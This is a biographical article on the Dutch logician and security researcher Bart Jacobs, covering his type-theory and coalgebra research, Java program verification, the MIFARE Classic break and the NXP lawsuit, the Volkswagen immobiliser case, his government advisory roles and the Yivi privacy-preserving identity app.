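# Bart Jacobs: from categorical logic to computer security, privacy and work connected to Safeguarded AI

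## Education, doctorate and early work in logic, 1987 to 2002

Bart Jacobs (born 1963) is a Dutch logician and computer scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, known in the Netherlands for his research group's work on insecure chip cards and for his views on privacy and digital government. He trained in abstract mathematics and came to security through the practical question of how to prove that a program does what its makers intend. When his group broke a widely used access-card chip in 2008, he deliberately went to the press. His former doctoral student Marieke Huisman explains in *Bart Jacobs*, a profile in the university magazine Vox, that he wants people to know what can go wrong.

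Jacobs studied mathematics and philosophy at Nijmegen and stayed there for his doctoral research from 1987 to 1991. According to *Bart Jacobs*, his member page at Academia Europaea, he was then a research associate in pure mathematics at Cambridge (1991–92), before working in the mathematics department at Utrecht (1992–94) and at CWI, the Dutch research centre for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam (1994–96). He returned to Nijmegen as a lecturer in 1996–97 and was a research fellow of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) there from 1997 to 2002. A short biography on the same site dates the fellowship from his return in 1996, but 1997 is probably right, since the list of posts has a separate entry for the lectureship and the list of his honours also places the fellowship under 1997.

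His doctorate joined category theory and type theory. Category theory is the mathematics of objects and the composable maps between them, and mathematicians use it to describe many kinds of structure in one language. For example, sets and the functions between them form a category, as do ordered sets and the functions that preserve order. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane created the theory in the 1940s, at first for algebra and topology. Type theory is older, and Bertrand Russell brought it into logic to prevent paradoxes. It is a formal system in which every expression has a type that limits how it can be used. Typed programming languages apply the same idea when they accept "x > 5" if x is a number but reject it before the program runs if x is text. Jacobs (1999), in *Categorical Logic and Type Theory*, finds it remarkable that two fields with such different origins are so closely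 related.

### Types that depend on values

In the simplest type theories, a type such as "natural number" is fixed. A dependent type theory also allows types that contain a variable standing for a value. Jacobs gives the example of Matrix(n, m), the type of matrices with n rows and m columns. A simpler example is List(n), the type of lists of length n made from the letters a and b. List(0) has one member, the empty list. List(1) has two members, List(2) has four (aa, ab, ba, bb), and List(n) has 2ⁿ. So List(n) is a family of sets, one for each n.

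Dependent types can describe operations more precisely. An operation that joins two lists takes a List(m) and a List(k) and returns a List(m + k). An operation that returns the first letter of a list can have the input type List(n + 1), so it cannot be applied to the empty list. Both List(m + k) and List(n + 1) come from substituting an expression for n in List(n).

All the lists together form one large set E, and a function p sends each list to its length. The set List(n) is then the part of E that p sends to n, which mathematicians call the fibre over n. Substituting 3 for n picks out the fibre over 3, which contains eight lists. Substituting n + 1 for n shifts the whole family by one place, so the two lists of length one are now at 0 and the four lists of length two are at 1. In general, a function f from an index set M to the natural numbers turns the family List(n) into a new family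 over M, whose set at m is List(f(m)). This is how the model represents replacing a variable in a formula. In a sound model, substituting n + 1 for n and then 2m for n must give the same result as substituting 2m + 1 for n in a single step.

All this is easy with sets. It is harder with richer types, such as the ordered structures computer scientists use to model programs that may never finish, because it is not obvious what a "family" of such structures is. Jacobs took the answer from algebraic geometry, where Alexander Grothendieck had developed fibred categories. A fibration consists of a "total" category lying over a "base" category, where every map in the base carries the structures above its end point back to structures above its starting point. This operation is a general form of substitution. Two substitutions in a row may agree with the combined one only up to isomorphism, meaning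 a reversible translation. Fibrations in which they agree exactly are called "split".

*Publications of Bart Jacobs* lists his 1991 thesis as *Categorical Type Theory*. Henk Barendregt, a logician known for his work on the lambda calculus (a formal language of functions), supervised it. The thesis used fibred categories to give a mathematical meaning to several type theories. A 1993 journal article set out one of its tools, the comprehension category, which is a fibration equipped with a way to add a new variable to a context. In the example, the context starts with a number n, and adding a variable l of type List(n) gives the context of all pairs (n, l). This is the large set E again, and its map to the numbers is the projection that drops l.

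In his thesis, Jacobs had made little of the connection with logic. He develops it in his 1999 book, which grew out of the thesis and which he wrote mostly at Utrecht and CWI. The book starts from the sentence "A logic is always a logic over a type theory", meaning that one must settle what kind of thing x is before reasoning about x. In categorical terms, one places a fibration of predicates on top of the structure that describes the types. The logical operations are then adjunctions, which are two-way correspondences between maps. For example, if Q is a statement that does not mention x, then "P(x) implies Q, whatever x is" holds exactly when "there is an x with P(x)" implies Q. This correspondence completely fixes the meaning of "there is". William Lawvere had found this pattern for the quantifiers and for equality. Jacobs adds, among other things, a similar account of quotients, the types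 formed by treating related elements as equal.

In practice, a mathematician who recognises the right categorical structure in a new setting can interpret the whole calculus there without working through it clause by clause. The book is more a work of organisation than of discovery, and Jacobs writes in it that it contains few theorems with deep mathematical content. A reviewer whose text appears in the entry for *Categorical logic and type theory* on MaRDI, a German portal for mathematical data, wondered how many computer scientists would have the stamina for the 440 pages before the later chapters on type theory.

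### Coalgebra and the behaviour of programs

Jacobs had been publishing on coalgebra for five years when the book came out. An algebra here builds things up, as when repeatedly adding one to zero produces the natural numbers. A coalgebra describes what someone outside an existing system can observe of it. It consists of a set of states and a function that gives, for each state, what is visible there and which states the system can move to next.

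A coalgebra can describe a box with a lamp, a button and four internal states, numbered 0 to 3. Each press of the button moves the box to the next state, and from 3 back to 0. The lamp is on in states 1 and 3. The coalgebra is a function from the set of states S to {on, off} × S, which sends 0 to (off, 1), 1 to (on, 2), 2 to (off, 3) and 3 to (on, 0). Someone who can only press the button and watch the lamp cannot distinguish state 0 from state 2, or this box from one with two states. States that no observation can distinguish are called bisimilar, and much of the theory concerns ways of proving that two states are bisimilar or that a property is preserved by every step. Jacobs wrote a tutorial on the subject with Jan Rutten in 1997 and later a textbook, *Introduction to Coalgebra: Towards Mathematics of States and Observations* (2016).

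In an object-oriented language such as Java, objects are boxes of this kind. A class describes objects that hold data in fields and act through operations called methods. Jacobs and Poll (2003), in *Java Program Verification at Nijmegen*, credit Horst Reichel with the first clear statement, in the mid-1990s, that such classes can be treated as coalgebras. Jacobs published his own paper on objects and classes as coalgebras in 1996. The coalgebra represents failures as well as normal results. Radboud University's project page *Reasoning about Java* gives the example of a method that should return a whole number. Started in some state, the method may hang forever, finish normally with a new state and a number, or break off with an exception, Java's signal for an error, and also leave a new state behind.

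### The LOOP project

This work on classes became a project in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or system meets a stated specification. A test tries a program on some inputs; a proof covers every input the specification allows. The Nijmegen project was called LOOP, for Logic of Object-Oriented Programs. It began with a small specification language for coalgebras and a compiler that translated specifications into the language of PVS, a program that checks proofs and helps people to construct them. The group then realised that the same machinery could handle the bodies of real Java methods. Jacobs, Huisman and four co-authors reported the first results in *Reasoning about Java classes* (1998). (A different Bart Jacobs, at KU Leuven, also works on program verification, and dblp's *Bart Jacobs 0001*, the Nijmegen researcher's page in a computer science bibliography,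 warns against confusing the two.)

In the mature version of the method, a programmer writes the specification as comments in the Java file, in a notation called JML. The LOOP compiler translates the program and specification into logic, and a person then uses PVS to prove that the program satisfies the specification. Jacobs and Poll illustrate this with a method of about a dozen lines that copies part of one array into another. Its specification is longer than its code because it has to cover cases such as copying within a single array. Suppose the array is 1 2 3 4 and the program has to copy the first three numbers one place to the right. Copying from the left overwrites the second and third numbers before copying them, and yields 1 1 1 1. Copying from the right gives the correct 1 1 2 3. The code therefore has to copy in the right direction, and the specification has to refer to the values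 the array held before the call. If the programmer overlooks this case in either the code or the specification, the proof cannot be completed. The specification also has to account for overflow, since Java's whole numbers have a fixed size and the sum of two large positive numbers can come out negative.

Huisman's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Java programs in higher order logic using PVS and Isabelle* (2001), came out of this project. It describes in detail the meaning LOOP gives to Java and compares PVS with Isabelle, another proof tool. In *A case study in class library verification*, Huisman, Jacobs and van den Berg (2001) examined Vector, a class from Java's standard library that stores a list of items that can grow. Its makers had written it without proofs in mind. Huisman, Jacobs and van den Berg proved that the number of items never exceeds the space set aside for them. They showed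 that this property holds for every newly created Vector and that each method preserves it, so no sequence of calls can break it.

Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Marieke Huisman* lists Barendregt, Jacobs and Hans Meijer as Huisman's advisers. Vox calls her Jacobs's first PhD student, while some biographical notes name only Barendregt as her supervisor. Dutch universities at the time allowed only full professors to serve as promotor, the formally responsible supervisor. Barendregt was a full professor and Jacobs was not, which most likely explains why some notes omit Jacobs. By the time of the thesis of Warnier (2006), another member of the LOOP group, Jacobs was a professor and signed as promotor himself.

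Coalgebra contributed less to this success than the history suggests. Jacobs and Poll write that coalgebras gave LOOP a convenient way to represent classes, but that the project hardly used the theory behind them. The original model, in which each class has its own private set of states, did not fit Java, where objects refer to one another and two names can point to the same object. The group had to replace it with a model of the computer's whole memory. LOOP also left out threads (parts of a program that run side by side), its users needed expertise in PVS, and on larger programs PVS could run for hours or crash. Nobody could prove that the group's logical account of Java was correct, since there was no other formal account to compare it with. The researchers instead tested it by comparing what programs did on an ordinary computer with what the logic predicted. Jacobs and Poll themselves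 find this reliance on testing somewhat ironic.

These limits favoured small programs in which mistakes are expensive, such as those on smart cards. Java Card is a reduced form of Java for the chips in bank cards and similar cards. Its programs are short and use only a small library, which the group could specify almost in full. From 2000 Jacobs and his colleagues published specifications and proofs for parts of that library, and they joined VerifiCard, a European project on verifying card software. LOOP's logic had at first let Java's numbers grow without limit, but overflow mattered in card programs, so the group gave the numbers their true fixed sizes. The largest program the group had verified by 2003 was a commercial card application of several hundred lines, supplied by an industrial partner. The proof work revealed bugs, but none that compromised security.

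A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but Jacobs and Poll concede that it is usually far from clear what it means for a card application to be secure, let alone how to express that in JML. Jacobs became professor of Software Security and Correctness at Nijmegen in 2002, when his KNAW fellowship ended.

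## The Digital Security group and the broken MIFARE chip

The title of the 2002 chair paired security with correctness, the subject of the LOOP project. Academia Europaea also lists a 2002 Pioneer award from NWO, the Dutch research council, which gave these grants to established researchers to build their own groups. From 2005 to 2011 Jacobs also spent one day a week as a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, working on secure software design and verification. The group around him in Nijmegen took the name Digital Security and was part of Radboud University's Institute for Computing and Information Sciences. By March 2008 it had about 25 researchers, according to the university's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008). Some worked on software security, others on how cards and computer systems establish a person's identity. The group had advised on the Dutch electronic passport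 and also studied electronic voting and cyber crime. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a professor of law and computing, recalls in Vox that Jacobs made a law course compulsory for security students in the mid-2000s, when few others did.

The Java Card proofs covered programs whose code the group could read. MIFARE Classic, the chip that made the group famous, had its functions fixed in hardware, so there was no program to verify. Its maker also kept the design secret.

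### A secret cipher with a short key

NXP, formerly Philips Semiconductors, developed MIFARE Classic in the mid-1990s as a contactless card with a small protected memory. Companies and government bodies used it in access passes, and transport companies used it in London's Oyster card and in the OV-chipkaart, which was then replacing paper tickets throughout the Netherlands. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) cites NXP's figures of more than a billion MIFARE cards of all types sold and about 200 million Classic cards in use. Many reports applied the billion figure to the Classic alone.

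When someone holds such a card against a reader, the card and reader first check that they hold the same secret key. Sending the key itself would reveal it to an eavesdropper, so each sends the other a fresh number, called a challenge, and checks that the answer could only have been calculated with the key. After that the door opens, or the ticket gate reads and changes the data on the card.

The calculation used a cipher called CRYPTO1 with a 48-bit key, which allows 2⁴⁸ or about 280 trillion keys. In February 2008 the Dutch research organisation TNO estimated that advanced equipment could try them all in about nine hours. Every extra bit doubles the work, so trying every key of 128 bits, a common length in modern ciphers, would take 2⁸⁰ times as long.

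But nobody can try keys without knowing the cipher, so part of the card's security came from NXP keeping the cipher secret. This was fragile, because the owner of a building can replace a leaked key but not a cipher built into the hardware of every card. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, concluded in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Publishing a design also lets outsiders find its mistakes, and MIFARE Classic had several. For example, its challenges were 32 bits long, which should allow about four billion different numbers, but the card's generator could produce only about 65,000.

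The harm a stolen key could do depended on the system. In many buildings all passes shared the same key, so anyone who found it could copy any employee's pass by getting close to it with a portable reader. The OV-chipkaart reportedly had a different key on each card, and a central computer looked for suspicious journeys.

### Who broke the chip

Two German researchers, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz, were the first to uncover the cipher. They cut the chip into layers, photographed them under a microscope and presented most of their findings at a hackers' conference in Berlin in December 2007, but withheld some details. The Nijmegen group instead reconstructed the cipher by studying how cards and readers responded to each other.

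The work began with Jacobs's colleague Jaap-Henk Hoepman, whom Garcia and colleagues thank for "starting it all". Gerhard de Koning Gans, a master's student, did the research behind the group's first practical attack, which recovered part of a card's memory. De Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia published it without Jacobs in *A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic* (2008). Another student, Roel Verdult, described in his thesis a device that could imitate a card using hardware that cost about €40. Jacobs is the last of seven authors on the main paper, which covers the cipher itself. It cites an unpublished manuscript in which he and Ronny Wichers Schreur formalised the chip's logic in PVS, the proof tool of the LOOP project, so he did take part in the technical analysis. His larger role was to head the group and decide, with the university, what to do with the result.

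### From the discovery to the court

On Friday 7 March 2008 the group found that it could clone the access pass to its own university building. According to Wouter Teepe, then a postdoc in the group, Jacobs immediately phoned Roelof de Wijkerslooth, the president of the university's executive board. Within hours the Dutch intelligence service AIVD called to ask whether it could visit. The university informed the government that day because the flaw might affect national security. AIVD specialists came to Nijmegen on Saturday and concluded that the attack worked. NXP heard about it on Sunday, and Trans Link Systems, the company behind the OV-chipkaart, on Monday. On Wednesday 12 March the responsible minister told parliament, and the group published a statement that described the flaw but left out the details needed to exploit it.

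In this approach, known as responsible disclosure, researchers first tell the maker about a flaw and publish it after allowing time for a repair. The group planned to present its full paper at a conference in Málaga in October, seven months after the warning. NXP wanted the flaw kept secret and tried to get the government's support. It also held the university and Jacobs personally liable for any damage.

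In June the group sent NXP the paper in confidence. When NXP objected, the university offered to let an arbitrator set the publication date, the Dutch computing magazine Computable reported before the hearing. NXP refused, and in early July it asked the court in Arnhem for an injunction against Jacobs and the university. The government stayed out of the dispute. The education minister and the state secretary for transport had just written to parliament that the decision to publish was the university's.

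The court refused the injunction on 18 July and lifted the temporary ban on speaking that it had imposed. It started from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, a court may restrict that freedom only for a pressing social need, and whoever asks for the restriction must demonstrate that need convincingly. NXP had not done so. According to Computable's *Krakers ov-chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008), the judge was not persuaded that publication would create security risks in the short term, and saw a great interest in informing the public, because people could then take measures against the flaw. The judge also found that the university had acted with due care.

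The judge attributed NXP's financial loss to the production and sale of a defective chip, for which NXP itself was responsible. The ruling came in summary proceedings, which decide urgent requests quickly, but it was enough for the paper to appear in October as planned. By then Jacobs was due to lead an eighteen-month project to redesign the transport card with strong cryptography, open-source software and no central record of people's journeys.

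### The dispute over disclosure

NXP's best argument was that its customers needed time. A software company can send out a repair within days, but a flaw in a chip stays until somebody replaces the card. After the ruling, NXP said the change would take some customers months and others years. It had introduced a successor, MIFARE Plus, earlier in 2008 to help them move. Its director Fred Rausch told the news agency ANP that the company had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning, and regretted that the paper would appear before NXP could take extra security measures, according to DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). In court, NXP called publication "irresponsible" and predicted "immense damages", according to *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer* by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008).

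The group's own progress gives this argument some weight, because a criminal could learn much more from its October paper than from its March statement. The attack announced in March required several hours of recording and a large table calculated in advance, and the group had not yet shown that the attack worked on systems with a different key for every card. The October paper describes an attack that took less than a second on an ordinary computer, and by then the group had successfully tried its attacks on the Oyster card and the OV-chipkaart.

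Jacobs had a principled answer and a practical one, which was that the secret would get out. In Vox, Teepe recalls Jacobs telling the AIVD that the people who knew it were young researchers and students who met their friends in the café every week, so it was better to make the news public in a controlled way. The AIVD accepted this. The German work also supports Jacobs, since a second team had independently uncovered most of the cipher. But this argument is stronger for announcing that the chip is broken than for publishing exactly how, because building owners could post guards or add a second check based on the March statement alone.

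The argument that secrecy protects bad design also applies to publishing the details. Garcia and colleagues conclude that the details of a secret system always come out eventually, and that until then secrecy only keeps experts from checking it. NXP had been selling MIFARE Classic since 1995, and customers had no independent way to judge it. The university added that others must be able to verify a claimed weakness so that security technology can improve. On this view, the paper was most useful to people who would choose or design the next card, while its risks fell on those who still depended on the old one. Seven months was too short to replace every card, and the court did not require the researchers to wait for that.

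### The Volkswagen immobiliser

Five years later an English court reached the opposite result in a case about research from the same group. An immobiliser stops a car's engine from running unless it can verify the chip in the key. In 2012 Flavio Garcia, Roel Verdult and Baris Ege found a serious weakness in Megamos Crypto, the cipher in an immobiliser used by Volkswagen and many other car makers. Garcia and Verdult had worked on MIFARE Classic.

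According to Communications of the ACM (2013), Thales designed the cipher in the mid-1990s, EM Microelectronic built it into a chip, Delphi built the chip into an immobiliser, and Volkswagen bought the immobiliser for its cars. The researchers warned EM in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present their paper. The usual notice is about six weeks for software and six months for hardware. EM reacted slowly, and Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013. Garcia had moved to the University of Birmingham that February, which allowed Volkswagen to sue in England.

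On 25 June 2013, Mr Justice Birss of the High Court granted a temporary injunction. Volkswagen had argued that publishing the cipher would "facilitate theft of cars", according to the ruling, as quoted in IOL's *VW blocks academics car hack paper*. The judge acknowledged the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars.

He also had to consider Article 10, but the legal question was different. Volkswagen had sued for misuse of a trade secret, and he had to decide whether it would probably win at a full trial. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* explains that an earlier English ruling had allowed people to take apart a product they had bought to learn how it worked. But the three researchers had worked out the cipher from Tango Programmer, a €1,000 product for making car keys, rather than by taking the chip apart, which would have cost about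 €50,000. The judge thought that the third company selling Tango Programmer had probably obtained the cipher improperly. NXP had no comparable argument in 2008, because the Nijmegen group had studied the cards and readers themselves.

The judge also criticised the researchers' conduct, calling responsible disclosure their "mantra" and a "self-justification" for what they had already decided to do. Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, a cryptographer, responded in an analysis of the decision, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2013) reproduces at length. They pointed out that the judge took responsible disclosure to mean only telling the manufacturer in advance. Researchers also use the term to include setting a publication date at the start and keeping to it whatever happens, because a manufacturer without a deadline has little reason to hurry. Carolina and Paterson feared that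 the ruling would discourage security research in Britain and make foreign researchers wary of British co-authors.

Their criticism of the definition is convincing, but the case also showed that the practice fails if a warning to a chip's maker never reaches the company whose customers are at risk. The judge accepted that the researchers were not to blame for Volkswagen's late discovery, but Volkswagen had less than three months before the conference, too little time to replace parts in millions of cars.

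Volkswagen sued the three researchers and their two universities. Jacobs was neither a defendant nor an author of this paper, but he was involved as head of the group in which the research had begun, and Computable reported in 2015 that he had been closely involved in the whole process. Lawyers negotiated for a long time without reaching an agreement, but an informal meeting in London in autumn 2014 produced a settlement. Volkswagen agreed to publication if the researchers removed one sentence describing part of the chip's calculations.

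The paper came out in August 2015, two years late. Jacobs said that the omission made it harder to reconstruct the cipher for malicious use and did not affect the scientific content. This was a partial concession to Volkswagen, because the researchers had refused to cut anything in 2013. He still held that disclosing weaknesses responsibly does more for security than keeping quiet about them, and he complained about the time, money and effort lost. He added that the affair did not encourage reporting flaws only to a manufacturer.

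## Government advice, iHub and the Yivi identity app

Jacobs advised the government on elections before the MIFARE affair made his group known. The Netherlands had adopted voting machines on a large scale in the 1990s, and few people asked how anyone could check the results. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) describes how a pressure group changed this. In October 2006 its founder, Rop Gonggrijp, showed on national television that swapping the program chips in the most common machine could make it count falsely. The campaigners also picked up radio signals from the machine's display. An accented letter in one party's name made the screen refresh at a different rate, so a listener nearby could tell when a voter chose that party.

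The responsible minister set up two committees, one to examine past decisions and the other to advise on future elections. Jacobs was one of the five members of the second committee, which the former justice minister Frits Korthals Altes chaired and which reported on 27 September 2007. It preferred paper ballots because people can understand and check them, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publication service. But it accepted electronic equipment that produced a paper vote for the voter to check, so it proposed a ballot printer. The voter makes a choice on a screen, reads the printed vote and puts it in the ballot box, and a scanner counts the votes after the polls close. The committee advised against machines that both stored each vote electronically and printed it, which more than half of the American states required, because the two records can disagree. If the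 memory holds 510 votes for a party and the box holds 498, the law has to specify which number counts.

The government withdrew the rules permitting voting machines that October, but the ballot printer also had a screen, and its radio signals could also reveal a vote. A shielded prototype weighed almost 100 kilograms, and officials would have had to test thousands of printers one by one. In May 2008 the government chose paper ballots, and poll workers returned to counting by hand. In 2013 a new committee, the Commissie onderzoek elektronisch stemmen in het stemlokaal, heard Jacobs as an expert. It again recommended ballot printers and electronic counting, this time from 2018, as Kiesraad's *Van Beek Committee recommends introduction of electronic voting and vote counting* (2013) reports. Dutch voters were still marking paper ballots in 2018.

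### Cyber security and the intelligence services

Jacobs was also an early member of the Cyber Security Council, which the minister of security and justice installed in 2011. The council advises the cabinet on its national cyber security strategy. Seven of its eighteen members come from business, seven from the public sector and four from science, according to the Cyber Security Raad's *CSR Jaaroverzicht 2023* (2024). In January 2023 it urged the government to reduce unwanted dependence on countries and large companies outside the EU. That August it asked for about €200 million a year for cyber security, after the outgoing cabinet had set aside roughly half of that for 2024. The council publishes joint advice, so outsiders cannot tell what any one member contributed. Jacobs was still a member in 2021, according to his university. He later left because he had served the maximum term, according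 to the University of Twente's *Cristian Hesselman appointed to Cyber Security Council*.

Jacobs also advised on the intelligence services. The 2017 act that governs them widened the powers of the civilian service AIVD and the military service MIVD to collect data in bulk, and it added new safeguards. From 1 May 2020, Jacobs sat on a committee, led by the diplomat Renée Jones-Bos, that evaluated the act for the Dutch government. According to the Staatscourant, the government gazette, the committee had to examine whether the law could accommodate new techniques, how the services applied the requirement to target their special powers, how long they kept data, and how they worked with foreign services. It reported in January 2021, but the government took until 1 September 2023 to send parliament an outline of a revised law, according to the CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2023*.

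Jacobs also belonged to the group of experts that advises the CTIVD, which checks whether the two services act lawfully. In *Stalemates in Dutch intelligence oversight*, a June 2023 article on relations between the services and their supervisors, he argued that the attempt to optimise the services' digital capabilities had derailed. Rowin Jansen, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject at the same university, gives a similar diagnosis in Radboud University's *Clear vision missing in oversight on Dutch secret services*. He warns that the system of controls grew complex without a clear vision, which led to legal deadlocks between the services and their supervisors.

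Civil-rights critics worried more about the proposed remedy. In 2023 parliament was considering a temporary act on investigations into countries with an offensive cyber programme. An article on about:intel, which also published Jacobs, objected that the government wanted permission to target the victims of hackers to be granted automatically. A victim's computer can lead investigators back to the attacker. The article appeared two weeks before Jacobs's and contains the best objection to treating deadlock as the main problem, which is that a supervisor who blocks an operation may be doing exactly what the law intended. The same forum reported in 2022 that the CTIVD's complaints department had used its binding authority for the first time and ordered the services to delete bulk datasets they held unlawfully.

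The dispute continued in September 2026, when the supervisors warned that plans by defence minister Yesilgöz would let the services watch citizens far more easily and with far less oversight, according to DutchNews' *Intelligence watchdogs warn new spy powers threaten rule of law* (2026).

Of these posts, only the one at the CTIVD may still be current. His June 2023 biography lists it, but his current university profile mentions advisory roles for government and parliament without naming them. He also chaired the advisory board of the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom, but had stepped down by 2021.

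Jacobs has also written about the history of espionage. In *Maximator* (2020), he revealed that Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France had shared intercepted communications and code-breaking knowledge in a secret alliance since the late 1970s. Weaknesses that American and German intelligence had built into the machines of the Swiss firm Crypto AG helped the alliance. He relied on three independent sources in the Dutch intelligence community and on several documents. *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020) reports that a German newspaper then published a handwritten note by an employee of the German intelligence service BND with details of two such European alliances.

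### iHub

The broken chips had economic as well as technical causes, because companies had chosen cheaper, less secure versions. Phishing emails raise the question of why people fall for them. According to Vox, Jacobs concluded that such problems also have economic, ethical and behavioural sides, so computer scientists and lawyers could not solve them alone. He invited Tamar Sharon, then an assistant professor in Maastricht who studied the ethics of technology, to speak to his research group, although he did not yet know her work. A few months later he asked her to help him set up iHub, Radboud University's interdisciplinary centre for digitalisation and society.

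At iHub, researchers from the humanities, social sciences, engineering and natural sciences work together on security, privacy and the control of data. For example, a lawyer can ask behavioural scientists how to stop phishing instead of blaming the users who click. Jacobs also worked on PEP, a technique for storing and exchanging patient data safely in medical research.

Jacobs's chair changed with his interests, from software security and correctness in 2002 to security, privacy and identity by 2021. Radboud University's page *Prof. B.P.F. Jacobs (Bart)* now lists him under iHub, legal history, and philosophical ethics and political philosophy.

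### How Yivi proves an age

Jacobs and his team in Nijmegen developed the identity app Yivi, formerly called IRMA. It uses attribute-based identity, which lets people prove a single signed fact about themselves without revealing the rest. A customer who shows a passport to buy wine reveals their name, date of birth and document number, although the law only requires the shop to know that they are over 18.

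With Yivi, the customer first loads her personal data onto her phone. She logs in with DigiD, the Dutch government's online login, and an issuer with access to official records, such as a municipality, looks her up. The issuer puts her name, her date of birth and the statement "over 18: yes" on a digital card and signs it. The phone stores the card, the signature and a secret key of its own. Computable explains that no central database keeps a copy of this data.

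At the till, the shop displays a code for the phone to scan and asks only whether she is over 18. The app shows her the request, and once she agrees, the phone sends "over 18: yes" with a proof that the issuer signed it. The shop learns the answer and which issuer vouches for it, but not her name or date of birth. The issuer does not learn that she bought wine.

The shop can trust the answer because some calculations are easy to check but very hard to do without a secret. In a toy version of a digital signature, the issuer picks two secret prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33. A number is a valid signature on a message if dividing its cube by 33 leaves the message as the remainder. The signature on the message 4 is 16, because 16³ is 4,096, which is 124 × 33 + 4. Anyone can check that, and somebody who knows the two primes can quickly find 16 from 4. A forger could also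 find it by trying all the numbers up to 33, but in a real signature scheme the product has hundreds of digits, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find its primes in a reasonable time.

Yivi's original cards use a more elaborate scheme called Idemix, which also starts from a product n of two secret primes. The issuer publishes n and some fixed numbers, Z, S, R₀, R₁ and R₂. A signature on a card with two attributes consists of three numbers A, e and v such that, counting only remainders after division by n,

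Z = Aᵉ · Sᵛ · R₀ᵏ · R₁ᵃ · R₂ᵇ

Here k is the phone's secret key, a is the code for "over 18: yes" and b is the code for the date of birth. If a seventeen-year-old changes "no" to "yes" on her own card, a changes and the equation fails. She would need the issuer's primes to compute a new A that repairs it.

The phone also has to prevent shops from recognising the signature. Before each use, it picks a random number r and replaces A by A · Sʳ and v by v − e·r. The first change adds a factor Sᵉʳ and the second removes it, so the equation still holds but A looks new every time. The phone sends the new A and the value a. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows values of e, v, k and b that complete the equation, without sending them. The phone computes this proof in response to a fresh challenge from the shop, so nobody can record the proof and use it again.

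The method proves that the phone holds a signed record, but only indirectly that the record describes the person holding the phone. A younger brother who knows his sister's PIN could use her phone to buy wine. The shop also has to trust the issuer, because a signed record can still be false.

In slides from early 2026, Dibran Mulder (2026), technical director of Yivi, describes a project that would let people abroad prove their age with the chip in a passport or identity card. The country that issued the document has signed the data on the chip, and the app can check the signature against a list of certificates from about 180 countries. The chip also has to sign a fresh number to show that it isn't a copy. Mulder contrasts this with services that estimate people's age from selfies, which he considers bad for privacy.

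### Adoption and the European wallet

Yivi has been more influential as an idea than as a product. SIDN, the foundation that manages Dutch internet addresses, took over its technical infrastructure in 2019, and the IT company Caesar Groep took over management and development from SIDN in autumn 2024, according to Yivi. The Privacy by Design Foundation, which Jacobs chairs, owns the brand. Its contract with Caesar requires the source code to stay open and the app to stay free for users, and Yivi's *Your digital identity in one app* adds that the company may not sell it.

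Yivi's history of the app doesn't include the number of users. Ronald Leenes, a professor of technology regulation in Tilburg, said in 2021 that IRMA was useful but few places accepted it, and that publicity for such a product is expensive. Itsme, an identity app founded by Belgian banks and telecom companies, has about 7 million users, more than 80% of Belgian adults, according to Biometric Update's *Itsme acquires iDIN in merger of Benelux bank-driven verification systems*. iDIN, the Dutch service it is absorbing, lets people identify themselves through their bank on about 300 websites. The banks could start with customers they had already identified, but Yivi has had to persuade users and shops at the same time, and neither group gains much until the other joins.

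The European Union may solve that problem, though perhaps for apps other than Yivi. Radboud University's *Bart Jacobs receives Stevin Prize* (2021) reported that the European Commission had adopted the ideas behind IRMA for its planned identity wallet. Member states must offer at least one wallet by December 2026, but the Netherlands and other countries have announced delays, according to Biometric Update's *Signicat warns lack of clarity, business model could hold back EUDI wallet*. The team behind Yivi wants it to become one of the certified wallets. Mulder explained in early 2026 that no wallet, including the government's own, could be certified until the Dutch authorities had finished the certification rules and then accredited an inspector. The draft rules came out later that year, in 24 documents with more than 1,100 requirements.

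The European system also uses different technology. Yivi has to support a format called SD-JWT, in which the issuer signs a list of fingerprints, one for each attribute, and the phone reveals only the attribute that matches one of them. This hides the date of birth just as well as Idemix does. But the signature stays the same, so two shops that compare their records could recognise a customer unless the phone uses a new signed copy each time. A recent revision of the European rules for age-verification apps comes closer to Jacobs's design, because it requires zero-knowledge proofs on phones that can support them. Yivi notes that the only such system named in the revision is a software library from Google. That is awkward for Yivi, whose stated goals include less dependence on big technology companies. Yivi's developers also warn that a large quantum computer could break almost all the cryptography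 that European wallets now use.

### PubHubs

Jacobs has also tried to apply the same principles to social media. In 2020 he and José van Dijck, a professor of media and digital society at Utrecht, wrote a paper on the politics and economics of electronic identity services. In 2021 each won one of the two highest Dutch science prizes, worth €2.5 million per winner, and they planned to use the money for a new social network, PubHubs. Jacobs hoped to have a test version within a year.

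PubHubs consists of separate "hubs" for groups such as a school class, a sports club, a library or a neighbourhood. In each hub, people use only the part of their identity that matters there, according to iHub's *PubHubs* (2024). A neighbourhood hub, for example, could require proof of a postcode but let people write under a nickname. The network has no advertising business behind it, and moderators oversee the conversations. Van Dijck discussed PubHubs as a decentralised network for Dutch public institutions in the Reimagining the Internet podcast episode *The Netherlands’ most important sociologist is building the other DPI*.

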